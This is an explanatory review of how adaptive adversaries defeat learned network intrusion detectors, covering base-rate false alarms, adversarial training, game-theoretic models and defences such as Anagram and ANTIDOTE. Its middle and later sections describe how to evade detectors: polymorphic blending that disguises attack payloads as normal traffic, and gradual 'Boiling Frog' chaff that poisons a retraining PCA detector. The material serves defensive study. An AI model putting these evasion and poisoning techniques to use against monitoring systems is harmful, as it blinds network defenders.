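# Robustness of learned agents to adaptive adversaries: the case of network intrusion detection

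## Intrusion detection and adversaries who adapt

Network intrusion detection is the automated search for attacks in a computer network's traffic. An intrusion detector monitors traffic as it passes and raises an alert when it classifies some of it as malicious, usually for a human analyst to investigate. The field dates from about 1980. A learned agent is a system whose decisions come from training on data or experience, whether it only classifies traffic or also takes actions. Early anomaly detectors were already learned agents in this sense, because they built their model of normal behaviour from data.

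Training rests on the assumption that future data will resemble past data. This assumption is reasonable for weather forecasting but much weaker when the people who produce the data want the model to fail. An adaptive adversary changes tactics in response to the defence, while an oblivious attack takes no account of it. A detector that does very well against last year's attacks can do badly once an adaptive adversary has studied it. Accuracy on a fixed collection of recorded attacks therefore can't show how a detector will fare against someone trying to get past it.

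### What a detector reads and how it decides

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header, with addresses, port numbers and a length, and a payload, which carries content such as part of a web request or file. The payload is often the most informative part, but encryption hides it. Many detectors therefore work on flows. A flow is all the packets of one connection, summarised by numbers such as duration, byte counts and timing. A flow record might show that a laptop exchanged 14 packets with a server over three seconds, sent 900 bytes and received 20,000. These numbers are the features, the inputs a model uses to classify the connection.

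Signature detection, the oldest commercial approach, involves no training. A signature detector compares traffic with a library of patterns that people wrote in advance, such as a byte sequence from known malware. It handles known attacks quickly but misses attacks that nobody has catalogued. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that vendors cannot keep their signatures secret once the product is on sale, so savvier intruders will vary their techniques to evade them. He also reviewed an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which the detection rates of signature systems fell sharply on previously unseen attacks.

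A classifier learns from labelled examples of benign and malicious traffic. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its scores separate the two groups, and the operator picks a threshold above which a score triggers an alert. The model can catch variants of the attacks in its training data, but there is little guarantee that it will catch an attack that looks different from all of them.

An anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic and flags whatever differs from it. In principle, this catches attacks nobody has seen before. But most unusual traffic is harmless, such as a new software release or a backup at an odd hour, and the detector cannot distinguish it from an attack. Axelsson also noted that an attacker might train the detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

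### Twenty attacks in a million flows

Whatever the method, the detection threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms, and the tradeoff is worse than most people guess. Suppose a network has 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 20 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones (its false-positive rate) raises about 20 true alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are real.

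Bayes' theorem gives the general form. With $I$ for "this flow is malicious" and $A$ for "the detector raised an alert",

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}$$

Here $P(I)$ is 0.00002, the base rate. It multiplies the detection rate $P(A\mid I)$, while a number very close to 1 multiplies the false-positive rate $P(A\mid\neg I)$. Improving detection from 99% to 100% therefore changes almost nothing, and the false-positive rate decides nearly everything:

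| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real (99% detection) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

Axelsson described the problem using audit records, or log entries, from a small computer installation instead of flows. He assumed a million records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion touching ten records, which gives the same base rate. He grouped the records into 100,000 events and concluded that a useful detector needs a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 per event. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time had rates orders of magnitude higher. He had no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he drew on studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills. From these he judged that most operators would stop trusting a device well before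 half its alarms were false.

The base rate is an assumption, as Axelsson said, and so is the unit of counting. Twenty malicious flows might belong to two intrusions of ten flows each, and an analyst needs only one alert per intrusion. If each flow had an independent 30% chance of detection, the detector would catch at least one flow of a ten-flow intrusion 97% of the time, so the operator could set a far stricter threshold. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because an attacker who finds a disguise that works for one flow will use it for all ten.

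*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alert is costly, but ignoring the alerts makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

All this limits how much robustness a defence can gain by raising more alerts. If an attacker disguises traffic well enough to cut detection from 99% to 50%, the defender can loosen the threshold until detection is back at 99%, but the false-positive rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Over a day's million flows, the change catches about ten more malicious flows and adds 4,000 false alarms. The detector looks robust by its detection rate, but only about one alert in 250 is now real, so nobody in the control room reads them any more.

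### What the opponent can do, and how often

An attacker can interfere with a learned agent during training or after deployment. Poisoning means feeding a detector misleading traffic while it trains or retrains. Evasion means changing an attack so that a trained detector classifies it as benign. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Detectors that retrain on live traffic are open to both for as long as they run, and many anomaly detectors must retrain this way because networks change.

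A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the adversary knows, can change, and wants. A white-box adversary knows the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to the input would lower the score fastest. A black-box adversary sees only outputs, such as whether a connection went through, and has to find weak spots by trial and error. For network traffic, the threat model also has to include whether the adversary alters features or packets. A feature-level attack edits the numbers given to the model, and these may describe a connection that could not exist. A packet-level attack edits real packets while keeping the traffic working, and the features are then computed from those packets.

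How much a test result proves depends on how far the attacker could adapt to the defence. In the easiest test, the defence faces a fixed set of attacks, and a good score shows that the detector recognises those attacks and perhaps close variants. In a harder test, the attacker knows the defence and designs one attack against it, so the tester must create a new attack for each defence. In the hardest, the defender retrains on the new attacks, the attacker studies the retrained model, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. NIST notes that many defences against attacks on machine learning are empirical, meaning they are used because they appear to work, and that they may fail as attackers' techniques evolve.

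### Training for the worst case

A defender who expects one well-designed attack can try to build that attack into training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the usual modern statement of the goal, in a form they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

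In the formula, an input $x$, such as the features of a flow, has a true label $y$. The adversary adds a change $\delta$ from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes that the threat model allows. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output for the changed input gets further from the true label, and $\max$ gives the largest loss that any allowed change can cause. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst cases over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of inputs and labels. The $\min$ over $\theta$ represents training, which looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make this average as small as possible.

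The goal is attractive because it covers a whole class of attacks instead of a list of known ones. If the loss stays small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack works. For a neural network, however, nobody can normally compute the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, a search that takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. They then trained the network on the altered inputs, a method called adversarial training. Searches from 100,000 random starting points reached very similar losses. They took this as evidence that they had not missed a much stronger attack of the same kind, but conceded that isolated worse cases could exist. Against their strongest white-box attacks, their 2017 networks classified 89% of handwritten digits correctly but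 only 46% of small colour photographs.

The set $\mathcal{S}$ of changes an attacker can make is different for network traffic than for images. For images, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel shift by up to a small fixed amount. In network traffic, padding a connection with extra bytes may be easy, but removing the bytes that carry the attack defeats its purpose. A model that withstands every small numerical change may therefore still fail against a large change that takes the attacker no effort.

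The other is that only the malicious side changes its inputs on purpose. Ordinary users alter their behaviour too, but not in order to trigger an alert. So the worst case belongs in one half of the objective only:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\pi_{-}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid -}\big[L(\theta,x,-)\big]\;+\;\pi_{+}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid +}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}(x)}L(\theta,x+\delta,+)\Big]$$

The minus sign marks benign traffic and the plus sign malicious traffic, $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is the set of changes available to that particular attack, and $\pi_{-}$ and $\pi_{+}$ are the weights of the two kinds of error. If the weights matched the base rate of malicious traffic, 20 in a million, a model that called everything benign would be wrong only 0.002% of the time, even in the worst case, but would catch nothing. Someone therefore has to choose the weights by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one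 missed intrusion.

### A spam filter that expects to be fooled

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a classifier that labels messages and an adversary that can alter malicious messages but not innocent ones. Each change lowers the adversary's utility and each malicious message that gets through raises it, so the adversary makes a change only if the gain exceeds the loss. The paper lists intrusion detection among the relevant fields, but its experiments are on spam. It also explains that methods for slowly changing data don't solve the problem because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier.

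The filter was naive Bayes, a simple model that adds up the evidence of each word separately. The spammer, who knew the filter completely, looked for the cheapest set of changes that would tip the total to "innocent". In one scenario the spammer could only add words, up to 20 per message. In another the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues then computed the classifier's best response, the strategy that does best against one fixed strategy of the opponent. For an innocent-looking message, their adversary-aware filter adds up the probability of every spam message that the spammer would have turned into exactly this text. The collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With a wrongly blocked message counted as ten times as bad as a missed spam, the results were these:

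| Filter and opponent | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Naive Bayes, spam with added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes, spam with synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The same filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it when only the opponent changed. It then recovered without raising any extra false alarms. A spammer who always disguises spam no longer sends the borderline messages that used to resemble legitimate mail, so the filter can let those pass.

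We can't assume that result holds on a network. Spam made up about 17% of this collection, whereas only 0.002% of flows were malicious in the example above. Zero errors in 2,412 messages also cannot rule out a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the rate that produced the 1,000 false alarms a day. The filter was also given the spammer's exact costs and method, while the spammer believed that the filter was still plain naive Bayes. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that it was unrealistic to assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. But they showed that an attacker without that knowledge can still learn enough about a linear classifier to construct attacks on it, and demonstrated this on spam data.

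### Who moves first

The spammer's advantage in the first round came from moving second. A smaller game shows this effect on its own. A defender can watch one of two channels, A or B, and an attacker sends an attack through one of them. If the defender always watches A and the attacker knows it, the attacker uses B and the defender catches nothing. If the defender chooses by a fair coin toss each time, the defender catches half the attacks on average, even if the attacker knows the odds. More generally, if the defender watches A with probability $p$ and the attacker knows $p$, the attacker picks the less-watched channel and the defender catches a share $\min(p,\,1-p)$ of attacks, which is at most one half. A defender who could see the attacker's choice first would catch everything. The channels and payoffs are the same in every case, so the results differ because of what each side knows when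 it chooses.

A trained detector with fixed parameters resembles the defender who always watches A. It gives the same answer to the same input every time, so an attacker who can probe it gets to choose second. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this order of moves. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first, and a follower observes the commitment and responds. Here the leader is the learner, who commits to a model with parameters $w$. The follower is whoever generates the data, and shifts it to minimise the sum of two terms, the loss from being classified in a way they don't want and a penalty for straying from the original data. The learner picks the $w$ that does best after that response.

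This differs from the worst-case objective, which treats the attacker's gain as exactly the defender's loss. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a fraudster wants profit, which conflicts with a mail provider's goals but is not their exact opposite, and that a defender who prepares for an attacker who only wants to do harm may give up more than necessary. They are equally wary of having both sides choose at the same moment and settle on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Playing an equilibrium strategy is safe for the learner only if the equilibrium is unique, the adversary plays it too, and the adversary has no information about the model. An attacker who can send test messages through the filter violates the last condition.

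In the Stackelberg model, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), the attacker has full information about the defender's predictor, and the defender has perfect information about the attacker's costs and possible actions. It is prudent to assume a well-informed attacker, but assuming that the defender knows an intruder's budget is closer to a convenience. The game is also hard to solve because the optimisation problem of the follower, the attacker, is nested inside that of the leader, the defender. Even the simplest linear case is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently. Brückner and Scheffer made progress by restricting the form of the game, and *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) still uses a linear predictor and squared error.

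A Stackelberg solution also covers only one commitment and one reply, whereas real defenders retrain. Dalvi and colleagues also let the filter and spammer update in turn over many rounds of the word-adding game. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium. Spammers added the most innocent words to their messages, the filter learned to discount those words, and the spammers dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, the filter treated them as innocent again, so its performance alternated between two values. The same cycle occurs in the channel game when each player responds to the other's last move, and the defender keeps moving to the channel the attacker is about to leave.

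## PAYL and attacks disguised as normal traffic

Wang and Stolfo presented PAYL in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2004). It is an anomaly detector that evaluates a packet by how often each byte value occurs in its payload. Different kinds of traffic use the 256 possible byte values very differently. A web request consists mostly of letters and punctuation, whereas the machine code in many attacks is full of values that web requests rarely contain. PAYL can detect this difference by counting byte values, without any knowledge of protocols or past attacks.

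### How PAYL scores a payload

During training, PAYL builds a separate profile for each combination of port (the number that identifies a service, such as 80 for the web) and payload length. It separates payloads by length because long ones are more likely to contain pictures or programs. Each profile records the mean share of the payload that each byte value makes up, and the standard deviation, which measures how much that share varies between normal payloads. PAYL merges the profiles of neighbouring lengths when they are similar.

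The score of a new payload is its distance from the matching profile:

$$d(x,\bar y)=\sum_{i=0}^{255}\frac{|x_i-\bar y_i|}{\sigma_i+\alpha}$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of byte value $i$ in the new payload, $\bar y_i$ is its mean share in training, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation. The small constant $\alpha$ prevents division by zero when a value never occurred in training. The formula simplifies the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from an average relative to normal variation. PAYL treats the byte values as independent and skips the squares and square roots, which makes it fast enough for busy networks. A threshold of 256 allows each value to differ from its mean by one standard deviation on average.

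Suppose payloads contained only three byte values, A, B and C, with mean shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose $\sigma_i+\alpha$ is 0.10 for A and 0.05 for the other two. An ordinary payload of 20 bytes might have 11 As, 6 Bs and 3 Cs:

$$d=\frac{0.05}{0.10}+\frac{0}{0.05}+\frac{0.05}{0.05}=1.5$$

An attack of the same length might have 2 As, 4 Bs and 14 Cs:

$$d=\frac{0.40}{0.10}+\frac{0.10}{0.05}+\frac{0.50}{0.05}=16$$

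With three byte values, the equivalent threshold is 3, so the attack triggers an alert and the ordinary payload does not.

Wang and Stolfo tested PAYL on simulated traffic that MIT Lincoln Laboratory recorded for DARPA in 1999. The test data contained 97 attacks that PAYL could in principle detect. The best version caught 57 of them with a false-positive rate below 1% on every port. On web traffic alone, it caught nearly all attacks with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. These rates are per packet, and the test data contained about 2.4 million packets, so a 1% rate could mean up to 24,000 false alarms in two weeks.

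They also ran PAYL on real traffic to their department's web server at Columbia University. A model trained in August 2003 flagged 1.3% of the packets in September, largely because people were uploading PDF files during the student application season. PAYL also found the Code Red II worm in the September traffic, even when it had trained on that traffic with the worm in it.

Wang and Stolfo described PAYL as resistant to attackers who imitate normal traffic. They argued that an attacker would not know the byte frequencies at a particular site, would have to listen for a long time to learn them, and would then still have to work out how to pad the attack to match. This argument relies on the site's normal traffic patterns staying secret from the attacker, and Wang and Stolfo did not test it.

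### Blending in

Wagner and Soto had already described imitation in 2002, in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, as a way to hide an intrusion from detectors running on the target computer. Those detectors watch system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and the attacker inserts harmless calls until the whole sequence looks normal. Kolesnikov, in *Advanced Polymorphic Worms*, applied the idea to network traffic. Polymorphic worms already changed their appearance with every copy to evade signature detectors, and Kolesnikov's worms also made the copies resemble normal traffic.

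*Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), describes how an adversary can evade PAYL by disguising an attack as normal traffic. The adversary already controls a machine that exchanges traffic with the target, and can therefore observe normal traffic. The adversary also knows PAYL's learning method but not the trained profile, and approximates that profile by running the same method on the observed traffic. The adversary then replaces the attack's byte values with ones that are common in normal traffic, adds padding to correct the remaining differences, and includes a small decoder that restores the original code on arrival.

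In the three-letter example, swapping A and C turns the attack into 14 As, 4 Bs and 2 Cs and lowers its score from 16 to 6, which is still too high. Adding 4 Bs and 4 Cs brings the score down to about 0.6, well below the ordinary payload's 1.5 (assuming that the same profile covers both lengths). To match the normal byte distribution exactly, the packet has to grow by at least a factor equal to the largest ratio between a byte's share in the re-encoded attack and its share in normal traffic. A makes up 70% of the re-encoded attack and 50% of normal traffic, so that factor is 1.4, and the packet grows from 20 bytes to 28. In a real attack, the decoder and the part that triggers the software flaw also take up room, and the attacker can't disguise them in the same way. Spreading the attack over several packets leaves more room for padding in each.

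Fogla and colleagues collected about 15 days of web traffic to their department at Georgia Tech in November 2004. PAYL trained on the first 14 days, about 4.4 million packets, and the attacker could learn from the last day. The attack exploited a known flaw in Windows Media Services. The baseline was CLET, a public tool that pads attacks to bring their byte frequencies closer to normal but does not choose its encoding for that purpose. For packets of 1,460 bytes, a threshold of 355 caught every CLET attack, and the threshold could drop to 82 before PAYL's false-positive rate reached 1%. The blended attack scored below 82 when it used three packets.

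The table gives the number of packets the attacker needed at each false-positive rate, with a separate encoding for each packet:

| PAYL's false-positive rate | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 1% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Even at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is far too high for human analysts, five medium-sized packets were enough to disguise the attack. The attacker's copy of the normal traffic profile stabilized after 8 to 14 packets of a given length, so defenders can't count on attackers needing too much time to learn a site's traffic.

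Fogla and colleagues also tried a version of PAYL that counts pairs of adjacent bytes, which should capture some of the byte order, but it did not help much. Pair frequencies vary so much between normal packets that the threshold had to be far higher. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attacker needed two packets of 1,460 bytes to get past the pair model and three to get past the simpler one.

Fogla and colleagues tested one exploit against one department's web traffic, and their attacker learned from the same network that the detector protected. They expected the attack, given more traffic to learn from, to also work on the newer PAYL introduced in *Anomalous Payload-based Worm Detection and Signature Generation* (2005), which can keep several profiles for one packet length, but they did not try it. They also conceded that detectors that look for executable code in a payload might catch a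 blended attack. Still, PAYL was supposed to resist imitation because the attacker would not know what the network's normal traffic looked like, and their attacker learned enough about it from a handful of packets.

### A hard problem with easy approximations

Fogla and Lee (2006) proved in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* that finding the best possible disguise is computationally hard for a broad class of payload detectors, which they modelled as finite automata. Such an automaton reads a payload byte by byte and rejects it if it contains a step that never occurs in normal traffic. In the pair model, for example, each step is a pair of adjacent bytes. The attacker looks for a substitution of byte values that makes the automaton accept the encoded attack together with its decoding key.

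Fogla and Lee proved that the blending problem is NP-hard by reducing 3-SAT to it. 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-hard, asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a detector and an attack, so that a working substitution exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. The blending problem stays hard even if the detector tolerates a fixed share of abnormal steps.

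The proof does not guarantee security. It shows that the best disguise is hard to find for some combinations of detector and attack, but not that PAYL and a typical exploit are among them. An attacker also doesn't need the best disguise, because any score below the threshold will do. For the single-byte version of PAYL, a commercial optimisation program took an average of 6.5 seconds on a 2 GHz laptop processor to find an encoding within 0.2% of the optimum. The simple substitution from the earlier paper had done almost as well. For the pair model, a search that repeatedly improved a random guess took about ten minutes, and three packets of 730 bytes then got past PAYL at a false-positive rate of 1%.

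Fogla and Lee also suggested fixing the detector by excluding from its score the byte patterns that most help blended attacks and contribute a lot to the scores of normal packets, but they reported no test of this. A defender would have to choose the patterns by looking at known blended attacks, so an attacker who learned of the change could presumably design attacks that blend in under the new score.

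### Longer byte sequences

PAYL's inventors accepted the criticism and replaced the model. In 2006 Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, presented a detector that ignores frequencies and records which short byte sequences have ever occurred in normal traffic. The score of a packet is the share of its sequences that are new:

$$\text{score}=\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{T}$$

$T$ is the number of sequences in the packet, and $N_{\text{new}}$ is the number of those that never occurred in training. A 1,000-byte payload has 996 overlapping five-byte sequences, so if 100 of them are new, the score is about 0.10. There are about a trillion possible five-byte sequences, far too many for reliable frequency estimates, but recording whether a sequence has occurred requires little data. Anagram stores this record in a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally misidentifies a new sequence as known but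 never a known sequence as new.

The design assumes that an attack on an unknown flaw must deliver something the server has never received before. Padding can make the byte counts look normal, but the attack code itself remains unfamiliar. After 90 hours of training, the detector used five-byte sequences to catch all the test attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.006% of packets on 72 hours of Columbia web traffic. A frequency model of the same sequences caught them all only at a rate of 0.089%. At 0.01%, one of the department's servers would have produced about one false alarm an hour, few enough for a person to check. However, the test set contained only half a dozen worms and other attacks, and the threshold was set to catch them all.

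Wang and colleagues then padded the Georgia Tech worm with long web addresses from the target site, so the padding contained only familiar sequences. Anagram still caught every variant, because 15–20% of the sequences in each packet came from the attack's own code. In the worst case, detection required a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. This is a fairer test than a fixed set of old worms, but the defenders designed the attack themselves and changed only the padding. They did not try to re-encode the attack code as familiar sequences too.

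Wang and colleagues also considered a more extreme attacker, who puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. Catching this attacker would mean flagging nearly every packet with anything new in it, or 10–25% of all traffic. They thought this could be acceptable if the flagged packets went to a slower, heavily monitored copy of the server instead of to an analyst. If the copy takes 20% longer per request, diverting 10% of the traffic adds 2% to the average response time. False alarms then take up machine time instead of human attention, so a defender can tolerate far more of them than Axelsson's calculation allows. However, the copy has to recognise the attacks reliably, because Anagram now does little more than choose which traffic to send there.

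### A secret choice of what to test

Anagram's other defence is a secret mask that each detector draws at random. The mask divides the bytes of a payload into two parts, and the detector scores each part separately against the same stored sequences and keeps the higher score. The mask assigns bytes in runs of at least ten, because shorter runs would break up too many sequences. Fogla and colleagues had proposed a similar defence for PAYL, counting pairs of bytes a random distance apart.

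If all the new sequences in the packet that scored 0.10 fall into one half, that half scores 0.20. If they divide evenly, both halves score 0.10. The higher of the two scores can't fall below the whole packet's score, apart from small effects where the runs meet, because the whole packet's score is an average of the two. An attacker who dilutes attack code with padding needs the padding to land in the same part as the code, and can't arrange this without knowing the mask. The mask doesn't help against an attack made up entirely of familiar sequences, because every part of it looks normal however the packet is divided.

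If the mask leaks, the attacker can divide the code evenly between the two parts, which returns the score to its level without a mask. The detector then gives roughly the same protection as plain Anagram, which did catch the padded worm. A leak would probably weaken a randomised PAYL more, because the attacker could then blend each part separately and plain PAYL offers little protection by itself.

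Wang and colleagues assumed that attackers could not learn the mask before they had compromised the machine, which seems optimistic. Anagram keeps the same mask from one packet to the next, whereas the defender in the channel game tosses the coin afresh each time. An attacker who can see which probes get through may therefore be able to infer the mask gradually. Drawing a new mask now and then would help and would take little work, since the stored sequences stay valid. The published tests measured only how the mask affects false positives. Over ten random masks for each sequence length, the average false-positive rate was about the same as without a mask, though the rate varied more. Wang and colleagues ran no attack that adapted to the randomised detector, with or without knowledge of the mask.

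### When the payload is unreadable

Encryption has since changed the problem more than the ingenuity of attackers or defenders has. Wang and Stolfo noticed in 2004 that encrypted traffic uses all 256 byte values about equally. They considered this an advantage, because PAYL could spot an unauthorised encrypted channel among readable traffic. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a flat byte distribution is normal. An attack inside an ordinary encrypted connection has the same distribution as the traffic around it, and the attacker doesn't have to observe, re-encode or pad anything.

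Anagram also does poorly on encrypted data, because nearly every five-byte sequence is new and harmless and malicious packets both score close to 1. Payload detectors can still work where the data is readable, either on the server or on a gateway that decrypts traffic before passing it on. Using a gateway means trusting it with the contents of every connection. A detector elsewhere on the network has to use flow records instead.

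## PCA detectors and slow poisoning of their training data

Encryption hides what packets contain but not how much traffic there is, and volume alone is enough to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004), Lakhina, Crovella and Diot built a volume-based detector for internet backbones using a statistical method called principal component analysis (PCA). Later studies retrained it every week on the previous week's traffic. An attacker who can send traffic across the backbone one week therefore has some influence on the model used to detect attacks the next week.

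### Why detectors retrain

Normal traffic varies with the time of day and shifts when users install new software or, as at Columbia, when applicants start uploading PDF files. Machine-learning researchers call such changes concept drift. As traffic drifts from the training data, a fixed detector makes more mistakes, so operators retrain it on recent data.

Nobody checks a week of backbone traffic by hand before training a detector on it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe an attacker who can add to the training data but can't change what the detector has already recorded. The attacker can add data just by sending packets.

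Poisoning usually aims to make the next model miss an attack, but it can also cause false alarms. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, attacked the spam filter SpamBayes with emails full of dictionary words, so that the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With about 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that it became unusable. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* describes a more targeted method, in which the attacker adds a hidden mark to a few training samples and the model learns to label anything with that mark as the attacker wants. Tests on ordinary traffic are unlikely to reveal this kind of backdoor, since the mark doesn't occur there.

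### From link volumes to an alert

The PCA detector measures the traffic on every link at regular intervals. On Abilene, a US research backbone, this gives a vector $y(t)$ of 54 measurements every five minutes. Traffic crossing the network adds to the volume on every link along its route, so the volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together.

Training subtracts each link's mean volume $\mu$ and finds the direction in which the measurements vary most, the first principal component:

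$$v_1=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\|\bar Y v\|$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the table of centred measurements, with one row per interval and one column per link. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Four components capture most of the variation on Abilene, and together they span what Lakhina and colleagues call the normal subspace. The detector splits each new measurement into a part inside this subspace and a residual outside it:

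$$y_a(t)=(I-VV^{\top})\,(y(t)-\mu)$$

The columns of $V$ are the four components. The detector raises an alert when $\|y_a(t)\|^2$ exceeds a threshold computed with a formula that assumes normally distributed residuals.

Suppose a network has two links whose volumes always rise and fall by the same amount. The first component then gives both links equal weight. If both links rise by 10 units, the whole change lies along the component and the residual is zero. If an attack adds 10 units to the second link only, PCA attributes 5 units on each link to normal variation and leaves a residual of $(-5,5)$. Its squared length is 50, so the attack triggers an alert if the threshold is 30.

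Now suppose the attacker spends the training week adding traffic to the second link, so that its volume swings twice as widely as the first link's. The component tilts towards the second link, to $(1,2)$. PCA now attributes $(4,8)$ of the same attack to normal variation, and the squared residual falls to 20, below the threshold. The attack goes undetected because the added traffic has made the second link so erratic that a surge on it looks normal.

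### A week of extra traffic

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested this kind of poisoning on Abilene data from 2004, when the network had 12 access points and 144 routes. They trained the detector on one week of data, then simulated a denial-of-service attack on every route in every five-minute interval of the following week, about 290,000 attacks in all. After training on clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of them.

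The attackers prepared by sending chaff, meaningless extra traffic, along the route they meant to attack. The least informed attacker sent it at random times. A locally informed attacker could see the current volume on the entry link. It sent chaff only when traffic was already heavy, and sent more the heavier the traffic was. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add chaff anywhere. They called this attacker unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the method. The best plan they found for it still put chaff only on the links of the target route.

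When chaff raised the average traffic on those links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of the locally informed attacker's floods and 38% of the all-knowing attacker's. With 30% more traffic, the all-knowing attacker evaded detection over 90% of the time, although an operator would probably notice that much chaff. An attacker can also try again after a failure. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing a 28% miss rate would need fewer than four attempts on average to succeed, compared with 27 against the clean detector.

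At 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the detector did little better than guessing, no matter how its threshold was set. In an earlier version of the experiment, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured a miss rate of 24% for 10% chaff and found that keeping more principal components didn't help. Every simulated attack had the same volume, regardless of how much traffic the route usually carried. The exact percentages depend on that choice, so they are less reliable than the comparison between clean and poisoned training.

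### Small steps over several weeks

A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention, so Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a gradual attack, which they named Boiling Frog. The attacker sends a little chaff in the first week and more each week after that. Before each retraining, the detector discards the measurements it flagged, but the model it used to flag them has already learned from the previous week's chaff.

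When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the miss rate reached 50% after three weeks. At 15% a week, it passed 70% in the same time. The detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff at growth rates of 5% or less. At 15%, it discarded much more at first, but the share fell to about 5% after about a month. Reaching a 50% miss rate in a single week required a traffic increase of about 18%. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the gradual attacker eventually adds nearly as much traffic, but each week differs little from the one before.

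This test used artificial traffic modelled on one week of Abilene data. The real traffic changed so much over six months that PCA didn't work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic is the easy case for the detector, which makes its failure there a strong result. But steady traffic may be easier for the attacker too, because natural changes never undo the previous week's poisoning.

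Cleaning the training data more thoroughly may not stop poisoning, because an attacker can plan for that too. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poisoned data to get past several common filters for anomalous training points. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

### Replacing variance with medians

Standard PCA looks for directions of high variance, and a few extreme values can greatly increase the variance. ANTIDOTE, the defence that gave the 2009 paper its name, instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the 12 becomes 60, the standard deviation rises to 22.6, but the median absolute deviation is still 1.

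PCA-GRID, an existing search method, finds the directions with the largest median absolute deviation. Rubinstein and colleagues combined it with a new threshold based on the Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values than the normal distribution does. The original threshold formula greatly underestimated the spread of PCA-GRID's residuals and would have flagged too much normal traffic.

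On clean data, ANTIDOTE and the original PCA detector performed about equally well. Nelson reports that 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker significantly worsened PCA's balance of missed attacks and false alarms but hardly changed ANTIDOTE's. Even without poisoning, PCA's residuals on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles were consistently small, so an attack there could easily go unnoticed. PCA-GRID left large residuals on nearly every route.

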